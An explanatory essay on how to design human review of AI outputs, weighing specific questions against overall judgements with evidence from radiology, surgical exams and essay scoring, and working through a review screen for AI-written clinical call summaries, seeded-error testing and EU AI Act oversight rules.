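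The experiment shows that *u* can be low, but not that an overall review would have done better, because no group of radiologists examined the same images without searching for nodules. A gorilla is also irrelevant to a patient's health, but a later study used findings that matter. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three of them failed to report the mass, and 15 the lymph nodes. Another group, who knew from a list that such things might appear, missed far fewer. Naming a problem in advance changes the probability that people find it from *u* to *a*.

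An experiment with surgeons and surgical residents comes closer to comparing *u* with *h*. The participants watched a video of an operation in which someone had left a swab at the edge of the picture and a suture in the middle. Some had to count the movements of two instruments, which is a kind of fill-in question, while the others just watched.

| Object | Noticed while counting | Noticed while just watching |
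|---|---|---|
| Swab at the edge | 3 of 39 (8%) | 16 of 34 (47%) |
| Suture in the middle | 35 of 39 (90%) | 31 of 34 (91%) |

Counting made people much less likely to notice the swab but didn't affect whether they noticed the suture, which lay where they were already looking. In another study, radiologists examined abdominal scans after hearing that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the relevant organ more thoroughly, yet they found abnormalities in the other organ about as often. The students who inspected software by scenario were also as good as anyone else at finding faults outside their scenario.

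These results suggest that a narrow question does little harm if the reviewer has to read the rest of the material to answer it. The software students had to read a whole document to list its data objects. But a reviewer who needs only one cell of a table can answer without reading any of the summary, so *u* for the sentence about the climate target may be close to zero.

Directed search also has an advantage, sometimes a large one. Hults and colleagues describe a study of brain scans from 60 patients with a certain kind of lesion. Neuroradiologists who read the scans routinely found the lesions in 39 patients (65%). Two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in about 93% of patients, on average.

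If we use these figures for *h* and *a*, and the 34% who noticed the breast mass for *u*, the break-even coverage is about 53%. But 70% of the radiologists noticed the swollen lymph nodes, and with that value for *u*, directed search would do better at any level of coverage. The numbers come from different scans and different doctors, so neither result is an estimate for any real task. Together, though, they show that the answer depends heavily on how visible the unlisted problems are.

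Hults and colleagues are cautious about most of this research because many samples were small, several articles do not explain how the researchers decided that someone had noticed the object, and in some studies people had reason to expect it. The remedy may depend on why people miss things. People who score well on tests of attention are better at finding things they know might be there, but apparently no better at noticing things they don't expect. If so, choosing more careful reviewers would do little to catch errors that the questions don't cover. Hults and colleagues suggest a further review by somebody with a different task.

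### Open reading misses things too

The coverage argument can make an overall review look better than it is, because a person who is free to notice anything may still notice very little. In *Don't blink* (Kates, Perche and colleagues, 2021), 90 physicians read four written radiology reports, with three minutes for each, and described any abnormalities. One report contained an out-of-place sentence, which for some physicians was a line from the television series *Doctor Who* and for others was a normal result from an eye examination, in the middle of a description of the patient's bones.

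Of the 44 physicians who had the television quotation, 33 marked it or commented on it. Only 10 of the 46 who had the eye examination did so. More experienced doctors did not do significantly better. Some may have noticed the eye examination without mentioning it, since nobody asked them about it directly and a normal result is, in one sense, not an abnormality. Even so, the instruction was very open, and nearly four in five of this group did not report a sentence that was plainly in the wrong place.

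Errors in AI outputs are usually more like the eye examination than the quotation. They use the right vocabulary and appear where a reader expects a sentence of that kind. Being free to notice anything helps a reviewer most when errors look strange, and such errors are becoming less common as models improve.

### Examiners who watch doctors at work

The best evidence for overall judgement comes from exams in which an examiner watches doctors and students perform a task, such as examining a patient. The examiner may tick off steps on a checklist or rate the performance as a whole.

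In 1996, 53 surgical residents carried out simulated operations at eight stations. At each station, one surgeon scored them on a checklist for the task and then on an overall rating scale, while another used only the overall scale. The overall ratings were more consistent across stations than the checklist scores and better distinguished junior residents from senior ones.

One explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness more than skill. An experienced doctor may need only three questions to reach the right diagnosis, but loses marks for skipping seven others that a beginner would have asked. An expert examiner can see that the doctor skipped them for a good reason.

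Later comparisons have been kinder to checklists. In a 2015 review, Ilgen and colleagues found that examiners agreed with one another about as well with a checklist as with an overall scale, though the overall scales remained more consistent across tasks. Individual studies point in different directions:

- *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found the checklist the least reliable of three formats. Overall ratings had a correlation of 0.27 with a knowledge test, and checklist scores had one of 0.14. With about 140 trainees, the difference between those two correlations could easily be due to chance.
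- *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* describes 45 physicians who performed ultrasound examinations of the heart. Both formats separated beginners from experts, and the checklist was the more reliable of the two. Its items used a five-point scale instead of the usual yes or no, which may have helped.
- *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* found hardly any difference in simulated emergencies with children. Agreement between raters was above 0.9 with both.

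The advantage of overall ratings seems to depend on how well the checklist is designed, especially on whether examiners can record more than "done" or "not done".

These examinations differ from the review of AI outputs in ways that favour overall ratings. An examiner watches the whole performance with either form, so in the model of checking, *c* (the chance that the reviewer checks at all) is close to 1 for both, and a checklist can't help by making the examiner look. With AI outputs, a specific question may help mostly by making people look. The examiners were also experts in the task, and they were measuring a person's skill, which shows in everything the person does. A wrong emissions figure is a single error, and the quality of the rest of the page is weak evidence of whether the figure is right.

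### Talks, colleges and job applicants

Splitting a rating into parts tends to make people more consistent when they judge quality without an answer key. The US National Institutes of Health once refused to adopt itemised ratings for research proposals because nobody had compared them with overall ratings on scientific material. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) made that comparison at scientific conventions, where some audience members gave each talk one overall rating and others rated it on five criteria.

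Raters who used the criteria agreed with each other more in four of the six sessions, and the difference was statistically significant in three of them. For posters, the gain was too small to rule out chance. As with the clause-by-clause ratings of AI summaries, averaging alone may explain some of the improvement. Nobody knew how good the talks were, so the study can't show which ratings were more accurate.

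In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments* (Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues, 2010), people evaluated colleges and job applicants. When they rated each characteristic separately, the combined score followed the characteristics more closely than their overall ratings did. The combined score also agreed better with the choices the same people made between pairs of colleges when there were 10 colleges to compare, but not when there were 60.

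These tasks were ideal for itemised ratings because the researchers had described the colleges by four characteristics and people rated those same four, so *q* in the coverage argument was 1. A real college has many more features, and a real summary can be wrong in ways that no one has listed.

Participants in all three experiments nevertheless preferred to give overall ratings. Arkes and colleagues tested the idea that people like overall ratings because they leave room for appealing but illegitimate considerations, such as an applicant's looks. Itemised ratings did generally separate the most relevant characteristics from the least relevant more sharply than overall ratings. Reviewers who object to a list of questions may have good professional reasons, but their preference alone is poor evidence that they would catch more errors without the list.

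### Who writes the questions

A list of questions about the wrong things can lead a reviewer to choose the worse answer, as well as to miss errors. *RubricBench* contains an example in which a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. One answer is a request for the rate, and the other is a total calculated with an assumed rate of 3%. A human-written rubric for this request includes a check that the answer points out the missing information. A model-written rubric has checks on the arithmetic instead, so a rater who followed it would reject the honest request for the rate and accept the total based on an invented one.

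The 92% and 61% that human raters scored with the two kinds of rubric measure agreement with human preferences, not detection of factual errors. A rater was counted as right when they chose the same answer as the people who had originally labelled the pair. People wrote the better rubrics as well as the labels, so shared taste could account for some of the 92%. The test was also small, with two raters and 100 pairs.

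The study had no condition in which people judged without a rubric, so it can't show whether the model's rubrics helped or misled the human raters. Only the language-model judges worked under all three conditions.

| Rubric | Human raters | Seven language models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | 39–57% |
| Written by a model | 61% | 47–60% |
| Written by people | 92% | 73–85% |

Each of the seven models judged slightly or moderately better with a rubric it wrote itself than with none, and much better still with one written by humans. Scores without a rubric were low partly because the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Overall impressions are especially unreliable on such pairs. On ordinary outputs, people may judge well enough without a rubric that a bad one would make their judgements worse.

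The model-written rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the criteria in the human ones, depending on the method. If criteria corresponded to errors, that coverage would be below the 57% break-even in the example above. More than half of the model-written items matched no human criterion. But the matching rules were strict, so a model's item that was somewhat broader than the human one counted as a miss. Unmatched items may also still be useful.

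Asking more questions did not make up for asking the wrong ones. Some methods generated about 15 items for each request and still missed about half of the items people had listed. Gemini 3 Flash judged 75% of the pairs correctly with only two items from the human rubric, but 58% with a full rubric it had generated itself. An organisation with little time would probably do better to have someone who knows the work write two questions than to have a model generate fifteen.

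The people who wrote the human rubrics saw only the request, not the answers. This kept polished answers from influencing their questions, but they also couldn't ask about claims the request did not call for. For example, if an AI summary includes an unrequested statement about a lawsuit, only someone who has seen the summary can write a question about it.

### Questions first, verdict last

A designer can combine the two approaches. The reviewer first answers the specific questions, then an open one such as "What else is wrong?", and only then gives a verdict on the whole output. The open question is meant to raise *u* in the coverage formula. If the specific questions cover half of the errors, reviewers find 45% of all errors with the original values, compared with 50% in an overall review. If the open question raises *u* from 0.1 to 0.3, they find 55%.

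Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony proposed a similar order for business decisions in 2019. A company deciding on an acquisition would list what it has to assess, use the facts to assess each item separately, and make an overall judgement only after finishing all the assessments. The delay is supposed to prevent an early impression from influencing the rest of the evaluation.

Delaying the overall judgement is modelled on an interview that Kahneman designed for the Israeli army in the 1950s. Interviewers asked factual questions about six traits, scoring them one at a time. They then closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall score. By Kahneman's account, this score predicted recruits' performance about as well as the sum of the six trait scores, and both did better than the old interview, which had relied on a general impression. But no interviewers gave the overall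 score before the trait scores, so the improvement may have come entirely from the factual questions rather than the delay.

The 1996 surgical examination tested half of the proposal, because one surgeon at each station completed the checklist before giving an overall rating. Those ratings were no more reliable or valid than those of the surgeon who had no checklist. The surgeons were experts who had watched the whole operation, so they may have learned nothing from the checklist. A reviewer who has not yet opened the source could learn more from the questions.

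*The Effect of Scoring Order* (Singer and LeMahieu, 2011) compared teachers who gave an overall score before scoring six traits, such as organisation and word choice, with teachers who scored the traits first. Separate groups gave only the overall score or only the trait scores. The teachers scored 257 papers by pupils in grades six to eight on a six-point scale.

| Order | Average overall score | Average of the six trait scores |
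|---|---|---|
| Traits first | 3.00 | 3.11 |
| Overall score first | 2.77 | 2.86 |
| Each alone, by different teachers | 2.79 | 2.81 |

Scoring the traits first raised the overall score by about a fifth of a point, while scoring them afterwards left it almost unchanged. Singer and LeMahieu suggest that teachers look for enough evidence of accomplishment to justify a score, and that going through six traits gives them more chances to find it. The exception was the trait for spelling, grammar and punctuation, where teachers mostly look for mistakes. It averaged about 2.9 in either order.

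Only six teachers scored the traits first, so they may have been more generous than the 28 in the other group. The statistical tests compared papers and did not account for differences between teachers. If generosity were the whole explanation, though, the six would probably have given higher marks for spelling and grammar too.

The result suggests that, when people review AI outputs, the kind of question matters more than its place in the order. A series of questions about what an output gets right, such as "Does the summary mention Scope 3 emissions?", may make the reviewer more inclined to approve the whole output. Questions that make the reviewer compare the output with its source should be less likely to have that effect. This is an inference from research on school essays, in which nobody counted errors.

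Teachers who scored the traits first reached the overall score very quickly. In one recording, the teacher's comments on the traits fill two pages of transcript and the overall judgement takes one sentence. Specific answers influenced the overall ratings in the Hosking study too. If the overall judgement only sums up the specific answers, it will be more consistent with the facts the reviewer checked, but it won't reveal anything new.

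Asking for the overall judgement first would keep it independent of the specific questions, but it could then influence the answers to them. One teacher who worked in that order had to remind herself that the scores didn't have to match. The average trait scores hardly changed, but they could stay the same even if a teacher raised the trait scores of papers she liked and lowered those of papers she disliked. Having a second person who hasn't seen the questions make the overall judgement avoids both problems but requires another review.

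## How should a review screen put its questions?

Suppose a doctor's practice uses an AI system to summarise telephone consultations from their transcripts, and staff review each summary before it goes into the patient's record. In one call, the patient mentions that penicillin once made her face swell. The doctor raises her dose of ramipril, a blood pressure medicine, from 2.5 mg to 5 mg a day and tells her to stop taking ibuprofen. The summary gives the dose as 2.5 mg, leaves out the reaction to penicillin and records that her chest sounded clear, though nobody examined her. Her date of birth and the advice about ibuprofen are correct.

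Commercial products make mistakes like these. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 565 notes that three products wrote about the same 142 consultations. About 31% of the notes had at least one verified failure, and the most common kind was missing or wrong information about allergies and medicines. Two of the products recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations.

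On a weak review screen, the summary fills the page and the transcript is behind a link. Below the summary are the question "Is this summary accurate?", a green "Approve" button and a grey "Reject" button. Clicking "Approve" takes the reviewer straight to the next summary, while clicking "Reject" means having to describe the problem and rewrite the sentence. An alert reviewer might wonder about the chest examination, but 2.5 mg is an ordinary dose, and the reviewer could not tell from the page that an allergy is missing.

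### Choosing what to ask

The practice can start with a list of errors that staff have had to correct, ranked by how much harm they could do and how often they occur. The list will include only errors that somebody noticed, so someone should also compare a random sample of summaries with their transcripts line by line. The list needs updating whenever the AI system changes, because a new version may make different mistakes.

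Designers can easily forget to ask about omissions. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in AI-written notes. A designer who turns each sentence of the summary into a question will never ask about the penicillin, because no sentence mentions it. The questions have to be based on what a good summary of such a call should contain.

The practice then chooses a kind of check for each fact.

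| Fact | Kind of check | Question or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | Automatic | A program compares it with the patient's record |
| Examination findings | Automatic | A program flags any findings in a telephone consultation |
| Dose of ramipril | Fill-in question | "What daily dose of ramipril should the patient take from now on?" |
| Allergies | Fill-in question | "Which medicines does the patient say she has reacted badly to?" |
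| Advice about ibuprofen | Item check | "Does the doctor tell the patient to stop taking ibuprofen?" |

An automatic check is best where another record already holds the right answer. A fill-in question suits a short answer that the reviewer can't guess and a program can compare with the summary. Advice is harder to compare because reviewers might word it differently, so an item check is more practical. The designer should take the name "ramipril" from the practice's prescription list. If the name came from the summary and the AI had confused two medicines, the question would repeat the mistake.

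A second language model could also look for missing facts, but it needs specific questions too. Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that differed in one fact and had language models score both. The models gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would pick out the flawed note in 50% of pairs.

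The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked each one against the note. But the two methods that did this detected only 25% and 37% of the notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 2.7% and 6.2% of the complete ones. Such a check can supplement the question about allergies, but it misses too many omissions to replace it.

### The revised screen

The reviewer first sees the questions and the transcript, without the summary. The screen shows every passage that mentions ramipril beside the dose question, with a few lines around each. In this call, the patient says early on that she takes 2.5 mg, and the doctor raises the dose several minutes later. If the screen showed only the early passage, the reviewer would type 2.5 mg and confirm the AI's error.

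Patients don't always use the word "allergy", so for that question the program also searches for names of common medicines and words such as "rash" and "swell". The full transcript is one click away in case the search misses something. The system that wrote the summary should not choose the passages, because it may pick the same ones that led to an error in the summary.

The ibuprofen question has three possible answers: "yes", "no" and "not stated in the transcript". A reviewer who answers "yes" or "no" marks the line that supports the answer, so both take the same effort. "Not stated in the transcript" has no line to mark, which could make it the easiest answer to give, so a reviewer who chooses it has to type the words they searched for.

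For a random half of the summaries, the question is instead whether the doctor tells the patient that she can keep taking ibuprofen. In this call, the right answer to that question is "no". A reviewer who always clicks "yes" will contradict the summary about half the time, which makes the habit easy to detect.

Once the reviewer has answered, the program saves the answers and shows the summary. The reviewer reads it and answers an open question, "What else is wrong or missing?" They don't yet see which of their answers disagreed with the summary, because that could distract them from the rest of the text.

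A reviewer can leave the open question blank without reading anything. The designer could instead ask which other statement has the weakest support in the transcript. That question has an answer even when the whole summary is right. Mitchell and colleagues propose similar prompts for important decisions, such as asking what assumption an approval depends on, but they did not test them.

Finally, the reviewer chooses "Release" or "Send back". Both take one click, and a colleague writes any corrections.

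### Which answers block a summary

In the example, the reviewer types "5 mg" and "penicillin". The program finds 2.5 mg and no allergy in the summary, so it blocks the summary even if the reviewer noticed nothing wrong. The automatic check has also flagged the chest examination. The practice needs to settle in advance what happens in such cases:

- **A failed automatic check** sends the summary back for correction.
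- **A mismatch on a question** blocks the summary until a second person has answered the same question from the transcript, without seeing the reviewer's answer or the AI's.
- **A missing answer** keeps the summary in the queue.
- **The reviewer's verdict** can stop a summary in which everything matches, but can't release one with an unresolved mismatch.

A practice that has several people review each summary might be tempted to go by the majority. That makes things worse if most reviewers miss the error. If each of three reviewers independently catches an error with probability *p*, then

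P(majority catches it) = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.4, a majority of the three reviewers catches only 35% of errors, fewer than the 40% one reviewer catches alone. If any one of the three can block the summary, they catch 78%. But false alarms also rise, from 4% to about 12% if each reviewer wrongly objects to 4% of correct summaries.

This can happen with real people. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51% of the cancerous ones on average, and majority votes of seven students missed even more.

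### How strong is the evidence for each step?

Nobody has tested this screen as a whole. In the table, "experiment" means researchers tested something close to the step on people checking AI outputs or suggestions, and "analogy" means the evidence comes from another kind of work.

| Step | Support | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| List errors from past failures | Analogy | Radiologists found more when they knew what might appear |
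| Use fill-in questions where possible | Analogy | Blank audit forms and double data entry |
| Check fixed facts automatically | Reasoning | A program doesn't get tired of comparing dates |
| Hide the AI's value at first | Experiment | People who had to think before seeing the AI's suggestion followed fewer wrong ones |
| Show the source passage | Experiment, with mixed results | Evidence without a verdict helped raters in one round but not in a later one |
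| Make "yes" and "no" equally easy | Experiment for the problem, reasoning for the remedy | Reviewers who had to type corrections accepted more errors |
| Vary which answer signals an error | Analogy, mostly discouraging | Reversed survey questions measure acquiescence better than they prevent it |
| End with an open question and a verdict | Reasoning | The order of scoring changed teachers' marks, but nobody counted errors |
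| Set blocking rules in advance | Reasoning | Reviewers may give in to the AI when they see a mismatch |

If the practice can make only a few changes, hiding the AI's value and asking for the dose seem most promising. I would drop the reversed question first.

### What the slower questions cost

At a guess, the weak screen takes a reviewer one minute per summary and the revised screen takes three: 30 seconds for the dose, 60 for the allergies, 30 for the ibuprofen, and 60 for reading the summary and reaching a verdict. For comparison, *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

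Suppose also that 50 of 1,000 summaries contain a serious error, and that reviewers release 60% of those 50 with the weak screen and 40% with the revised one. The practice can sort summaries by risk, for instance by picking out calls in which the doctor changed a medicine. Say the riskiest 200 summaries include 30 of the 50 with serious errors.

| Plan | Reviewer minutes per 1,000 summaries | Wrong summaries released |
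|---|---|---|
| Weak screen for all | 1,000 | 30 |
| Revised screen for all | 3,000 | 20 |
| Revised for the riskiest 200, weak for the rest | 1,400 | 24 |
| Revised for the riskiest 200, weak for a random half of the rest | 1,000 | 28 |
| Revised for a random third, no review of the rest | 1,000 | 40 |

Using the revised screen for every summary takes 200 extra minutes per additional error caught, compared with about 67 when it is used only for the riskiest summaries. A practice with no extra time can still make time for the slower questions by skipping half of the low-risk summaries, but the gain is small. Better sorting would increase the gain. If the riskiest 200 summaries contained 40 of the errors, reviewers would release 24 wrong summaries instead of 28.

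Random sampling alone catches few errors, but it is useful for estimating how often the AI is wrong, which the practice needs to know before choosing between these plans.

The quality of the sorting can matter even when two AI systems are almost equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. At three minutes per case, the difference would be 288 minutes per 1,000 cases.

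Low-risk cases still deserve some review. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates payment reviews in an American food assistance programme. Even if the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases met the target in just 21 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised that to 27, because people could find kinds of error that the AI could not.

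The table leaves out the time staff spend on false alarms. If the revised screen raises false alarms from 2% to 6% of the 950 correct summaries, staff have 38 more to look into, which takes another 190 minutes at five minutes each.

Whether all this is worth it depends on what an error costs. Leaving false alarms aside, the revised screen pays for itself when

extra minutes per summary < error rate × fall in false approvals × minutes lost per released error

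With the assumed numbers, the two extra minutes are worthwhile if a released error takes up more than 200 minutes of somebody's time. A wrong dose could easily take more than that, even without counting the harm to the patient, but a misspelt street name would not.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an AI reviewer that checks figures in company accounts. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors when it could look up one line, 48% with three lines and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped far more than any later one because the reviewer tended to choose a suspicious line. People may behave differently, but a practice that can ask only one question should probably ask about the fact the AI most often gets wrong.

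### Testing the screen with seeded errors

The false approval rates in these calculations are assumptions. The practice can measure the actual rates by planting known mistakes, called *seeded errors*, among the outputs under review. It would randomly assign each reviewer to one of the two screens. Having each reviewer use both would be cheaper, but someone who has answered the specific questions may keep looking for those facts when using the weak screen.

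Both groups should review the same mix of correct summaries and summaries with seeded errors, so that the practice can count false alarms as well as false approvals. The program must also keep the seeded summaries out of patients' records, even if a reviewer releases them.

Some seeded errors should concern facts the questions don't cover, such as which knee hurts, and they should make up about the same share of errors as they do in everyday summaries. Otherwise the test will favour the revised screen.

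Planting a convincing error is hard. Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from 126 notes, but 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained in some form or the note no longer read naturally. They also found that all 98 clinician-written notes they examined differed from their transcripts in some important way. The practice should therefore build its answer key from the transcript and have a second person confirm each seeded error.

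### How many reviews the test needs

A small test can easily miss a real improvement. To detect a fall in the false approval rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the number of independent reviews of seeded errors needed for each screen is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. The square roots describe how much the measured difference would vary by chance, first if the screens were equally good and then if they really differed. The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist.

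For a fall from 60% to 40%, *p̄* is 0.5 and the formula gives

*n* = (1.96 × 0.707 + 0.84 × 0.693)² ÷ 0.2² ≈ 97

Smaller differences need much larger tests, because the difference is squared. A fall from 60% to 50% would take about 388 reviews per screen.

These numbers assume that every review is independent, as if each came from a different person. In practice, one reviewer will see several seeded errors, and a careful reviewer will tend to catch more of them than a careless one. If each reviewer sees *m* errors and the answers of the same reviewer correlate at *r*, the practice has to multiply *n* by

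1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With ten errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, and the test needs about 185 reviews per screen, or 19 reviewers. If each reviewer also sees 90 correct summaries, reviewing takes about 32 hours with the weak screen and 95 hours with the revised one.

A small practice can't find 38 reviewers, so several practices would have to share the test, or the company that sells the software could run it. Giving a few reviewers many more summaries is a poor substitute because, at the same correlation, 90 correct summaries checked by one reviewer provide only as much information about false alarms as nine summaries each checked by a different person. The reviewers should also see a variety of seeded errors, because a result based on the same ten errors might depend on how hard those ten were to spot.

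### How many errors to plant

The share of seeded errors can change how people review. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for things such as weapons in luggage. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but they were about as good at telling targets from everything else as when targets were common. If half of the summaries in a test contain errors, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would in ordinary work, and raise more false alarms. Planting errors at the same rate for both screens keeps the comparison fair, but only a realistic rate shows how many errors will get through in daily use.

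Planted errors may also help reviewers find real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, the researchers added displays with planted targets and pointed out each target afterwards. Detection of the other targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and false alarms did not change significantly. But in another experiment, students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the planted displays. So a medical practice that plants only wrong doses shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing missing allergies.

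Epping and colleagues found a similar effect on a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels. People missed fewer of these when cancerous cells made up 50% of the practice images with known answers, rather than 20%. The change shifted the balance from misses towards false alarms, so it would suit a practice where wrong doses are a bigger concern than wasted time.

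*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image, so the benefit isn't certain. Still, planting a few errors once the review screen is in use would at least show whether reviewers are getting worse. Airports already do this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers a break or more training when they miss planted errors, but warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees.

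### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't prescribe how to question a reviewer. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what overseers must be able to do: understand the system's limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, override them and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement. These requirements don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for AI systems that are high-risk because they fall under the product laws in Annex I. A log of approvals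 can't show that reviewers catch mistakes, so organisations that have to comply could test their reviewers with seeded errors.
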